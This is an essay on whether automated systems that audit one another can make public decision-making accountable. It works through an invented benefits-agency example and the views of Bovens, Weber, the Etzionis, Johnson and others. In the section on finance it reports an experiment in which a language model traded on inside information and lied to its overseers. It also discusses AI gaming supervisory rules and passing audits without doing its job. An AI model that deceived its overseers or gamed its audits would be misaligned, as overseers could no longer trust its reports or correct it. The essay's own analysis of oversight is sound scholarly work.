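# Automated decision systems that audit one another: can a machine hierarchy carry accountability?

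## What accountability, audit and hierarchy mean for automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or a case. Public agencies use such systems to pay benefits and sort visa applications, and lenders use them to rate borrowers. *Bureaucracy*, an essay on digital government by Raso and Adelmant, describes Norwegian software that uses government databases to identify who should receive child benefit and pays them without an application or a caseworker. Canada uses a tool to sort tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens. The tool approves applicants with low-risk characteristics, and officials review only the applications it flags.

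A system of this kind can make more decisions in a month than an ordinary staff could re-read. One response is to have software do the checking too. An auditing system is software that checks another system's decisions or reports and records what it finds. In an audit chain, each system reports to the one above it, which audits it. Powell (2016), in *Accountable machines*, compared such an arrangement to a bureaucracy with an accountable chain of command. Whether the chain would make anyone accountable for the decisions at the bottom depends on what accountability, hierarchy and audit mean, and the everyday senses of those words are too loose to settle the question.

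### A benefits agency with two auditing systems

An imaginary benefits agency uses a decision system, D, that makes 100,000 decisions a month (all the numbers here are invented). Of these, 5,000 are wrong. For example, D refuses someone who qualifies or pays someone too much. If officers re-read every case at ten minutes each, a month's decisions would take them nearly 16,700 hours, which is full-time work for more than a hundred people.

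So the agency installs an auditing system, A1, which checks every decision and catches 80% of the errors. The agency corrects these 4,000 errors, and 1,000 remain. A second auditing system, A2, re-checks the 96,000 decisions that A1 passed and reports to H, the human head of the agency. If A2 also catches 80% of the errors that reach it, it finds another 800 and leaves 200. The share of wrong decisions has fallen from 5% to 1% and then to 0.2%. With *n* such levels, 5,000 × 0.2ⁿ errors would remain, so a third level would leave 40.

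This arithmetic is generous to the chain. It assumes that neither auditing system flags a correct decision by mistake, and that the agency corrects every error it learns of. It also assumes that A2 does as well on the errors A1 missed as A1 did on the whole lot, which fails if the two systems have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would give. (The backup software on the first Ariane 5 rocket, as Kroll (2020) recounts in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, ran the same computation as the active copy, and both crashed.)

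Even on the generous assumptions, H knows less than the arithmetic suggests. The reports that reach H show the 4,800 errors that were found and corrected, but not the other 200, because neither auditing system found them. The claimants are probably the ones who know about those 200, if anyone does.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountability" more loosely, as a general term of praise for good government. Bovens wanted a narrower definition that researchers could use to establish whether a given official or agency is subject to accountability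 at all.

Under this definition, the actor must have an obligation, formal or informal, so an agency that publishes whatever it likes about itself isn't giving an account. The actor must address a particular forum, such as a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum needn't be the actor's boss, and courts usually aren't. The forum must also be able to ask whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, so a report that no one can query isn't enough.

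Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. The possibility is enough, and the consequence can be a fine, a dismissal, a veto or a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can only expose mismanagement and recommend a remedy, leaving parliament to put pressure on the minister. In the agency described above, A1 has no power to punish anybody, but under this definition it wouldn't need any, provided that someone acts on its findings.

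Accountability is also retrospective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same idea, allows that a forum may monitor an actor while it works, but places accountability itself after the fact. If A1 monitors D in real time, the monitoring only prepares for an account that somebody gives later.

Relations of this kind can form a chain. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each group accounts to the one that gave it power. Bovens observes that every link between the two ends is therefore both an actor and a forum. An audit chain formally has the same structure. A1 would be the forum for D and an actor towards A2, while A2 would be the forum for A1 and an actor towards H. But Bovens was writing about officials and organisations, and his definition doesn't by itself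 settle whether software can owe an explanation or face a consequence in any sense that matters.

### What accountability is not

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it, and an audit chain could supply most of them without supplying accountability.

Transparency is the concept closest to accountability. The agency could publish D's code and every monthly error count, but no one in particular would have to read them or respond. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability that may give forums the information they need. Transparency can also provide too little information. In Kroll's example of a computerised lottery, the rule (draw a winner at random) is fully transparent, but the operator could still run the draw a million times in private and announce the result it prefers.

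Accuracy is also different from accountability. D is right in 95% of cases, and the chain might raise that to 99.8%, but a claimant who is wrongly refused does not gain anyone to question because the system is accurate. Conversely, an official who makes a mistake, explains it and takes the consequences is fully accountable. "Accurate" is also hard to define. Kroll distinguishes a system that follows its rules from a system whose rules are the right ones. He describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Those patients did die less often, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, but the model was dangerously wrong as a guide to who needed care. An auditing system that compared the model's predictions with the hospital's records would have found nothing wrong.

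Legal liability is a debt to someone who has been harmed, and a person or organization can owe it without explaining anything. After the Ariane 5 failure, which destroyed a rocket and satellites worth about $370 million, the European Space Agency was clearly liable for the cost. Yet according to Kroll, no individual or part of the development team was held directly responsible. The benefits agency could likewise compensate the people D had refused, month after month, without ever having to explain why D refused them.

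Control is also wider than accountability because it includes orders, incentives and rules that direct conduct in advance. If the agency's programmers cap the payments D can make, they control D, but no one has explained any conduct to anyone.

Auditing systems are best at producing records, which Kroll treats as necessary for oversight. Records must faithfully describe what the system did and be impossible to alter between the event and the review. But they do little for accountability if people ignore them or never see them. A log of 4,800 corrected errors becomes part of an account only when H, or somebody else, can ask about it and act on the answer.

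### Who answers when many hands took part

A claimant who asks who made a decision may find that several parties contributed to it. In the United Kingdom's Universal Credit, a welfare benefit claimed online, claimants enter their own details, employers supply wage data through the tax office and software calculates the payment. Raso and Adelmant conclude that automation disperses officials' work among many people and tools rather than removing it. An error may have begun with any of them, or with whoever designed the software.

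Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or each individual in proportion to what they did. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he thinks suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can start with the minister or director, who takes the blame in public and then calls subordinates to account inside the organisation, and they do the same with theirs. Most public organisations officially use this hierarchical method, and an audit chain under H would follow it too. Its known weakness is that it can be unfair, since the person who takes the blame may have had little to do with the fault.

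### Hierarchy

The method depends on an organisation with a particular structure, which the German sociologist Max Weber classically described in *Bureaucracy*, published after his death. According to Weber, in a modern administration, rules fix what business each office handles and what commands it may give. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials work from written documents, which the office keeps, and apply general rules that a newcomer can learn and that leave no room for personal favours.

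These features seem to provide what accountability, as Bovens describes it, needs in a large organisation. Fixed competences show who should explain a decision, and the files supply the evidence. The rules give the forum a standard to judge by, and supervision provides the forum.

Software already meets some of these requirements. D does one job and can log every step of it. Providing a stated rule is harder. If programmers wrote the conditions for a benefit into D, a lawyer can compare them with the statute. If D learned its rule from past cases, no one set the rule in advance, so it did not receive even the basic scrutiny that, as Kroll notes, a rule gets when engineers and policymakers construct it. A1 might then have an exact record of what D decided but no stated rule to compare it with. Some oversight may still be possible, because an overseer can judge particular cases afterwards and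 build up a standard from them, although it is less obvious that an auditing system could do so.

People who borrow Weber's account of office hierarchy tend to leave out two details. First, in his account the governed can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one by a regular procedure, so information enters from below as well as passing between officials. The imaginary agency has no such procedure. A1 examines D's decisions, A2 examines what A1 passed, and H reads A2's reports, but a claimant can't appeal to any of them. Second, once the division of competences is fully developed, a higher office isn't simply entitled to take over the business of a lower one. It supervises work that remains the lower office's own, whereas A2 goes through the same decisions as A1 a second time.

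### Kinds of audit

CAG of India's *General Standards*, the rules of that country's national auditor, describe public-sector auditing as a systematic process of objectively gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions match established criteria. Without criteria, the auditor has only an opinion. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100* (2025), the international standard for government auditors, also lists three parties among the elements of an audit: the auditor, the party responsible for the matter under audit, and the users of the report. In the agency, A1 and A2 are the auditors, the agency is responsible for D, and H is the user.

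Auditors can examine different things. Some re-check decisions, as A1 and A2 both do. Re-checking every case gives each claimant whom D has wronged a chance that the audit will find the error, but it takes the most work, since the amount grows with the number of decisions.

An auditor can instead examine the checker's work. A2 might test whether A1 had applied its criteria properly without rechecking most of the 96,000 decisions, perhaps by taking a sample. A 1% sample is 960 decisions, of which about ten would be wrong. An auditor who found all ten could tell H that A1 had probably missed about 1,000 errors, though about 990 of them would stay uncorrected until someone looked for them. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the sample would take 160 hours, so one human officer could do it in a month.

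The third option is to certify a process. The auditor checks whether the agency tests D, keeps proper records and has the procedures that a law or standard requires, then passes or fails the agency. New York City, for example, requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. A certificate covers many decisions cheaply, but it is only indirect evidence about any one of them. Kroll points to the many data breaches at organisations that held certificates of good security practice.

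*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system itself, and indirect verification, in which the auditor reviews evidence from tests run by the audited organisation. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but the paper bases its framework on verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because an auditor who runs the tests may lack the distance to judge them. This is an argument for separating A2's job from A1's, and for having A2 audit the checker rather than repeat the check.

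Lam and colleagues also distinguish internal from external audits, and this distinction counts against the chain. In an internal audit, the audited party does the work itself or gives it to contractors without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, while an independent party carries out an external audit. A1 and A2 both belong to the agency, so adding A3 and A4 would only lengthen an internal audit. It might also add to what the accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Lam and colleagues cite, called the "regress of mistrust", in which trust moves from the audited organisation to its auditors, who then need auditors of their own. Any chain of auditors has to end somewhere, and the agency's ends at H.

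People disagree about whether a chain of auditing systems is enough as long as a human commands it. Some think it is. Others hold that only people and institutions can answer for a decision, so the systems can supply evidence for an account but can never give one. A third view is that supervision from above is too little, whoever exercises it, and that review must also come from outside the chain and from the people whose cases it decides.

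## The case for systems that audit and report to one another

Powell's comparison with bureaucracy grew out of a January 2016 workshop at the London School of Economics (LSE) on the power of algorithms in online platforms. The LSE Media Policy Project (2016) organised the workshop to explore what social research could contribute to the design of accountability mechanisms. According to Powell, who taught at the LSE, participants' technical proposals included using machine-learning systems (software that derives its rules from data) to verify the outcomes of other systems' decisions. Participants also proposed that designers build each system so that others can audit it and it can audit "other related systems".

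Two systems could audit each other as equals. Powell added the hierarchy. She thought the proposals looked like "an especially accountable version of bureaucracy", by which she meant a way of dividing up work, with many separate accountability processes, each the responsibility of an entity that reports to another.

Powell wrote that trust in such a structure depends on "the capacity to validate decisions". In the imaginary benefits agency, H should trust A1 only if A1 can distinguish D's right decisions from its wrong ones and A2 can check whether A1 has done so. A1's position above D isn't enough. Powell doesn't explain how anyone would establish that A1 and A2 have these abilities, but without them the higher levels add rank without checking the decisions below.

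She concedes to critics that bureaucracies grow voluminous, get bogged down in their own procedures and become opaque, and that they can carry out war or discrimination efficiently. She thinks the same is true of algorithms. But she takes the resemblance as a reason not to be afraid, because more than a century of social science has shown which problems to avoid. This is a fair point in favour of the model, since people who invent a new form of oversight rarely have such a long record of failures to study. Still, she names no specific findings or remedies, and people can know about a problem without being able to avoid it. Weber saw bureaucracy as a precision instrument that any dominant interest could use, and a better chain of command doesn't prevent that.

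Powell worried less about auditing than about governments, which she thought had begun to treat citizens as separate consumers of services, much as companies profile individuals in order to sell them things. A city can use a pothole-reporting site to respond to thousands of individual complaints, but she asked whether any algorithm could value what a library service does for a whole community. She hoped that systems built to support decisions for collective benefit would also be more accountable. *Shadow of the Smart Machine*, a second version of the essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, puts more weight on this aim and leaves out the suggestion that related systems audit one another. An audit chain wouldn't achieve the aim by itself, because A1 can check whether a claimant met the conditions for a benefit but can't judge whether those conditions are good for the town unless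 somebody gives it a criterion.

### The Etzionis' AI Guardians

Powell thought machine auditing might be a good way to organise oversight. Later that year, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argued in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that there was no alternative to it. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed "AI Guardians", programs that check whether other programs have strayed too far from their programmers' guidelines and, if so, bring them back. They observed that oversight already existed, since workers have supervisors and businesses have accountants, but thought the need for software to do part of it was new.

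One reason was drift, since some systems keep learning after their release. A self-driving car that notices other cars breaking the speed limit may start to break it too, and its program would then differ from the one an inspector certified before the car went on the road. The Etzionis doubted that any person could follow such changes, let alone in real time. People also struggle to see into these systems, because a company keeps the code secret, the public lacks the training to understand it, or the program is too complex even for its own programmers. Finally, the systems make many choices without asking anyone, as an automatic emergency brake does when it stops a car. The benefits agency could deal with drift by freezing D between updates, but D would be no easier to understand and would make just as many decisions.

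Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary lawsuit. For three years, a bank has used a program to decide on loans. The bank stipulated that the program must not use race or any stand-in for race, such as a zip code. Black applicants show the court that the bank refused them while approving white applicants with no better credit scores. The law punishes deliberate discrimination more heavily than unintended discrimination, so the court needs to know whether the programmers put race into the program or the program found a stand-in by itself. An expert witness can't tell by reading the program, which keeps no record of its steps. The Etzionis conclude that the court needs another program to examine the bank's.

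That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the loan program keeps no record of its steps, an auditing system has none to read either. The auditor could submit thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's race, or in a likely stand-in for it, and measure the difference in approvals. This would be good evidence of how the program behaves, but evidence of what the programmers intended is more likely to be in their emails and contracts, which a court can demand from people.

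Between them, the two articles describe several types of guardian:

- An interrogator investigates after something has gone wrong. If a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, the interrogator would find out whether the program used illegally obtained medical records or worked out the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements.
- An auditor checks a system's output for a particular fault. It might look for financial-planning software that steers customers towards products in which the software's developers have a stake.
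- A monitor works alongside a system as it runs. It would travel with a self-driving car and check that nothing the car learns leads it to break the law.
- An enforcer acts on what it finds. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's computers and the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer could alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance.
- An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and instructs that person's other software accordingly, for example to invest only in socially responsible companies.

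The ethics bot gives instructions in advance, so it doesn't audit anything. Of these systems, the enforcer comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense because it can impose a consequence. But it imposes that consequence on the contractor, a firm with something to lose, and not on a program.

The Etzionis argue that an overseer can be less capable than the system it oversees, as long as that system can't outwit it. A household circuit breaker, for example, is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, yet it is reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency. If they are right, an audit chain doesn't need ever more capable systems towards the top.

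This works where a fault is easy to measure. A circuit breaker only has to cut the power when the current exceeds a fixed limit. A few lines of code could likewise stop any payment above the legal maximum, however complicated D was. But to find a claimant D has wrongly refused, A1 has to weigh the same evidence of income, illness or residence that D weighed, and a much simpler program would probably do this worse. The Etzionis themselves give up part of the argument in *Keeping AI Legal*, where they predict that guardians will have to become smarter as the programs they oversee improve.

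The Etzionis argue that the people who build and use these technologies should have ultimate authority over them because they bear responsibility for them. Owners and users would commission some of the guardian programs, while courts and law-enforcement authorities would use others, so some would belong to bodies outside the organisation they check. Every program, guardian or not, would have an off switch. The Etzionis admit they have "no new answer" to the old question of who guards the guardians.

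An off switch also gives people less authority than it seems to. The Etzionis would let a car's software overrule a driver who took control and drove dangerously, so the driver's last resort would be to stop using the car. A benefits agency can't easily stop using its payment system. If H turned D off because of 200 suspected errors, every other claimant's payment would stop too.

### Weber's hierarchy as a design for software

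A more ambitious version of the proposal uses Weber's account of bureaucracy as a blueprint for controlling software. Each system, like an official, would have a narrow area of responsibility and a set of rules to apply. A higher authority would promote it to more important tasks only after it had done well at less important ones. Fixed duties and strict subordination make human organisations slow to adapt, but advocates see that rigidity as an advantage in machines, because a system that can't redefine its own job is easier to control.

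Critics answer that bureaucracies add rules much more readily than they repeal them, until no one inside can change anything, even when everyone sees what needs to change. They add that capable people learn to game the measures their organisation judges them by. Robert Moses, the official who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, rose through its bureaucracy and used it for his own ends for decades. A capable program may be just as hard to restrain with the rules of an office hierarchy.

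Advocates reply that such faults come from the limits of human officials, who can take in and pass on only so much information. Software might keep track of all the rules and work out which ones to change. Whether software could do this depends on how the rules interact. If an agency has 40 rules, a reformer has 40 things to check if each rule can be considered separately, 780 pairs if any two rules may conflict, and more than a trillion combinations if any combination may matter. Software could easily handle 780 pairs, but each new rule doubles the number of combinations, so faster processing would soon stop helping in the last case.

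The reply is weaker against the example of Moses, who understood the organisation very well and used that understanding against its purposes. Better communication between systems wouldn't prevent this, and might help a system that had learned to pass its audits without doing its job.

### Recent proposals and systems in use

Some of the most detailed recent arguments come from finance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that bank supervisors still rely on PDF reports, database dumps, periodic inspections and conversations. A bank's AI can supply those reports in the required format while it looks for ways around the requirements, such as a form of borrowing that the rules count differently. The two economists propose linking the supervisor's AI directly to the bank's. The supervisor's system could query the bank's system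 about how it would respond to a market shock or a new rule, and check the answer against regulatory standards. By sending the same query to many banks, it could also estimate whether they would all start selling at once. The banks wouldn't have to share their underlying data.

In a later article for the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they argue that crises which once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours. By the time human supervisors notice an unusual market movement, prices may already have shifted sharply. They also doubt that the usual penalties work on software, because an algorithm does not care about fines or lost bonuses.

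Their proposal has an advantage over the benefits agency's chain because the auditing system would belong to a public authority, not the bank. But both pieces cite an experiment in which researchers told a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to maximise profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its human overseers. A system that would mislead a person might also mislead a supervisor's software, and its answer to a hypothetical question isn't a record of what it did. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to be least reliable in an unprecedented crisis, when supervisors would need it most.

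Public bodies have so far tried smaller versions of the idea. Banks usually have three lines of defence against risk: the business units that take the risks, the specialists who monitor them, and the internal auditors who check both. In 2025 a deputy chief executive of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, encouraged banks to explore using AI in the second and third lines, the HKMA (2025) reported when it launched a new round of trials. If a bank used AI in both lines, its third-line system could audit its second-line system, much as A2 audits A1. That October the HKMA selected 27 projects from 20 banks, including some that use AI to check the quality of AI-generated output. Trials were due to begin in early 2026.

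Singapore's government already uses software to test other software. GovTech Singapore's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes a suite of tools called AI Guardian. Its Litmus tool tests an agency's AI system with inputs designed to expose its weaknesses. Its Sentinel tool filters out unsafe or irrelevant content before it reaches the system or its users, although GovTech Singapore's product page, *Sentinel*, labels it a proof of concept. Agencies still have to decide who is responsible for each AI system and keep people involved in critical areas.

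In a trial that began in August 2025, Singaporean agencies and Google used AI agents that can operate a computer by themselves to run safety tests on chatbots before release. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents tested reliably at scale in various languages and saved much manual work, though the process was "not entirely error free". Because these tests take place before release, they would not reveal a wrong answer that a chatbot that passed might later give a particular citizen about a benefit.

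In the United States, some public programmes use software closer to where decisions are made. Michigan has an AI "case reader" for food-assistance applications, built on a Google platform. The state told reporters that all applications are subject to review, but Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes the state's earlier trouble with software that automated the review of unemployment cases. The federal health department plans to use ChatGPT and other tools to read audit reports from all 50 states continually, according to Oneindia's *HHS AI audit review to track state reports and reduce fraud risks*. That software would examine the auditors' work, as A2 might examine A1's. Critics have warned about errors and bias.

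Each of these projects supplies one or two links in a reporting chain. None of the organizations involved describes a working chain in which systems report to other systems through several levels, so the evidence for the full model is still indirect.

### What software could do that officials cannot

In *AI auditing AI*, Shark, a public-administration scholar at George Mason University, credits auditing systems with scale, consistency, speed, transparency and accuracy. Shark wants people to set the standards and interpret the results, and software to do most of the checking. Human offices can't match some of these advantages at any realistic cost, while others depend heavily on how an agency builds the audit chain.

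The clearest gain is scale, since A1 checks every decision rather than a sample. The US brokerage regulator FINRA already uses algorithms to review hundreds of billions of market events a day for signs of fraud and manipulation, which no staff could do by hand. The Etzionis add that software doesn't tire and has no interests of its own, so it is less likely to misuse private information. But its owners do have interests. A1's consistency also has a drawback, because it is likely to make the same mistake on every file of the same kind. When two officers disagree about a file, one may catch what the other missed.

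If A1 took one second per decision, it could check a month's work in under 28 hours, while human officers would need nearly 16,700. A1 could also check each decision before D sent it out, so a claimant whom D had wrongly refused might never miss a payment. An audit that reported a year later could only recommend compensation.

Automated systems could also keep better logs. A caseworker usually writes down a decision and perhaps a reason for it. Software, if designed to do so, can store every input, the program version and the result, so that an auditor can rerun the decision years later. In the Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann warn that complex proprietary systems leave only a limited audit trail. Even a complete log of a learned model's calculations may not contain a reason that a claimant could understand and dispute.

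Perhaps the most useful difference is that an agency can test an auditing system and then copy it. It could plant 500 decisions it knew to be wrong among D's output and count how many A1 found. If A1 found 400, its detection rate would be about 80%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. If A1 had also found 4,000 real errors, H could estimate the total at about 4,000 ÷ 0.8 = 5,000, so A1 would have missed roughly 800 to 1,200. Powell made the capacity to validate decisions the basis of trust, and this test is one way to measure it. In a simple test of this sort, the organisers of the Singaporean trial planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses on government websites, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the agent correctly identified them.

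The estimate is accurate only if A1 catches planted and real errors at the same rate. Suppose that A1 catches 80% of the planted errors but only half of D's real ones, because D makes kinds of mistakes that no one thought to plant. A1 would then find 2,500 real errors, and H would calculate that about 625 remained when the true number was 2,500. A human office can run such tests too, but it learns little about one officer from testing another, whereas a result for A1 holds for every identical copy doing the same work. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever it updated A1 or D.

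## The case that only people and institutions can be held to account

H could test A1 with planted errors to estimate how many wrong decisions it had missed, but a claimant affected by one of those decisions would still have nobody to question about it. Some scholars think that no improvement to A1 could change this, because software can't owe anyone an explanation, take the blame or suffer a penalty.

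### Accountability as a social practice

Deborah Johnson's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) sets out this view in detail. Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, accepts most of Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum. But she points out that the definition describes existing practices and fits badly when the two sides disagree. On a strict reading, a president who denied owing the public an explanation wouldn't be accountable, so nobody could defy accountability.

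Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice. By demanding explanations, questioning them and imposing sanctions, people gradually establish who owes an account to whom. Even an evasive answer can help establish this. A company that responds to complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable work has still conceded that the public may ask it for an account.

Johnson argues that the practice of accountability exists to constrain power. An algorithm does nothing until people build it, feed it data and act on its output, so the power lies with its designers and users, and they should answer for it. She also holds that algorithms can't have beliefs or obligations, explain their behaviour, respond to questioning or face consequences.

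She compares the problem to the collapse of a bridge. Investigators who find that a beam failed can ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineer specified the wrong dimensions, the contractor installed it wrongly or the authority let too much traffic across. Engineering has norms for each of these jobs, so investigators can say who fell short. Designers of algorithms have few such norms for things like choosing data or deciding when a model is accurate enough. The benefits agency lacks them too. A1 catches 80% of errors, but H can't say whether A1's designers did their job badly unless somebody has set an acceptable rate for decisions about people's income.

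### Who answers for one wrong refusal

Suppose that D refuses a woman housing benefit because a national register still lists her at an old address, and that A1 and A2 both approve the refusal. If D had worked alone, three groups besides H might have had to answer for the mistake: the people who built D, the officials who chose it and set its rules, and the office that runs the register. If each auditing system also has its own builders, officials and data supplier, there are nine such groups.

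Many of these people have a true excuse. D's builders can say that the agency knew D was wrong in 5% of cases and installed A1 to deal with that. A1's builders promised that it would catch 80% of errors, and it did. A2's builders can say the same. H can say that the monthly reports listed 4,800 corrected errors and did not include this one. The agency would have paid the woman if either auditing system had caught the mistake, so D's builders can blame the auditing teams, who can blame each other.

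*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) examines excuses of this kind. It updates a list of barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum drew up in 1996, one of which is the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable. It gives the hypothetical example of a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as the program performs as promised, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they predicted. Every level of an audit chain also has an expected error rate, and a claimant can't refute it with a single case.

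The political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed the problem of many hands long before machine-learning software made it worse. Thompson (1980) rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold either the top of the hierarchy or the whole organisation responsible. He preferred to judge individual officials by what they had caused and whether they had acted willingly and knowingly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or equally excused. Leaders who ritually "take responsibility" usually suffer little, and the search for the people at fault often stops there.

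Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's error without having foreseen it, because some faults are so common that any competent official should take precautions against them. An out-of-date address is surely such a fault, so H's excuse looks weak. But Thompson concedes that the harm from a large failure can exceed the sum of the individual wrongs.

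The chain does have one advantage over a paper office. D's log would show the old address, and the logs of A1 and A2 would show that both passed the file. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* treats tracing harm through many components as a solvable technical problem. So an audit chain may make it easier to find what caused a refusal but harder to say whose job it was to prevent it.

### Accountability sinks

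The economist Dan Davies calls arrangements that leave people in this position "accountability sinks." According to the publisher's description of his book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), these systems delegate decisions to a complex rule book or set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. One of Davies's examples is an airline passenger who loses a seat to a member of the airline's loyalty scheme. The passenger can complain only to the gate attendant, who didn't make the rule, and the managers who did never hear the complaint.

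Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this test, automation alone doesn't create a sink. A clerk on the agency's helpline could answer for what happened next if the clerk could correct the woman's address and reopen her case, but not if the clerk could only read out D's decision. H and D's developers could change how D works, but her case doesn't appear in the audit reports.

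In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that some managers build accountability sinks to protect themselves, but other sinks appear because the ordinary idea of accountability is hard to apply to decisions made on an industrial scale. His example, taken from Bovens and Paul 't Hart, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An investigator could blame staff at the contractor Morton Thiokol, who ignored warnings about rubber seals in cold weather, or poor communication between the contractor and NASA. They could also blame NASA's new practice of launching unless someone identified a specific danger, or the competition for funds that gave NASA a reason to keep to its schedule. All of these explanations can be true at once, and the choice among them depends partly on whom the investigator wants to find responsible.

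An audit chain fixes that choice in advance. A1 and A2 examine individual decisions, so they can detect that D misjudged a file, but not that H should never have bought D or that the legislature gave the agency too little money to employ caseworkers.

### What software can and cannot supply

Part of this argument depends on defining accountability as a practice among people, which excludes software automatically. Identifying what an audit chain would lack requires examining each element of accountability, and software supplies some of them quite well.

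Keeping records is the easiest part of accountability for machines to handle, and correcting errors isn't much harder. If A1 finds that D used an old address, it can reverse the refusal and start the payment the same day. Many claimants would prefer this to an apology from H six months later.

Explanation is more disputed. Johnson wrote before language models were widely used, and her statement that algorithms can't give explanations or respond to questioning now needs some qualification. A language model could write to the woman that D had refused her claim because of the address in the register, and then answer her questions. An accurate letter would help her even if no person wrote it, because she would know what to contest. People don't always have access to their own reasons either. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), a review of Davies's book, argues that effective leaders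 often can't know exactly how they do things.

But producing an explanation is different from owing one. Johnson answers in a footnote that someone who designs an algorithm to explain its behaviour gives it an obligation only in a metaphorical sense. If the letter is false or never arrives, the woman has a complaint against the agency that owed her an explanation, not against the program that should have written it.

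Software falls furthest short on sanctions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that penalties influence officials because people have a permanent aversion to losing things like status and liberty. Developers can make a program respond to incentives, but they can just as easily make it stop, and they or an attacker can delete its record of a penalty. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. Other philosophers have proposed modifying, isolating or deleting a misbehaving program as a form of censure. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

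If sanctions exist only to prevent future errors, an overnight update by D's developers to every copy may well be better than a fine. But an update puts no pressure on the official who accepted a cheap system without testing it, and that official may choose the next one too. Johnson's point about power matters most here.

Companies are a harder case for this view. A company has no feelings, yet courts fine companies and regulators demand explanations from them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that sufficiently autonomous AI agents will need to be accountable in much the same way as other users, possibly with some form of "personhood". A law might, for example, require each agent to hold a fund to pay compensation. But fines affect a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. Thompson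 observes that when an organisation is held responsible, its individual members bear many of the consequences. If A1 had such a fund, a penalty would have an effect only through whoever had to refill it.

### Responsibility as a design choice

Schmitz and Bryson agree with Johnson that software can't answer for a decision, but they deny that using it must leave a gap in responsibility. They use the term "ethics sink" for a gap that stays hidden because people mistakenly treat a machine as a moral agent, and they argue that such sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it. The bureaucratic office Weber described already relied on files, rules and procedures, which shape decisions without answering for them. An official can cite a rule and still be responsible for applying it, and Schmitz and Bryson think an AI system can have the same status as the rule.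 They would call it negligent for an agency to choose a system that keeps no records and obscures who approved what.

They propose three rules for public bodies, which they call the Moral Agency Framework:

1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that an AI system affects. The responsible person must have both room to decide and something to lose. Someone with only something to lose is a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they couldn't steer.
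2. Ensure that people can verify the system's output in the setting where they use it. They don't have to understand how the system works inside.
3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor "stewardship", meaning the long-term ability of public institutions to serve the public good.

The first rule would change the benefits agency considerably. H, the only person in the chain, is nominally answerable for 100,000 decisions a month and has no realistic chance to consider them, which comes close to making H a crumple zone. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, find a similar problem lower down in organisations, where staff remain responsible for decisions made with software but usually have no say in whether or how to use it. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and a digital tool that employers and works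 councils can use to map who is responsible for what and to find "responsibility vacuums", where nobody is responsible.

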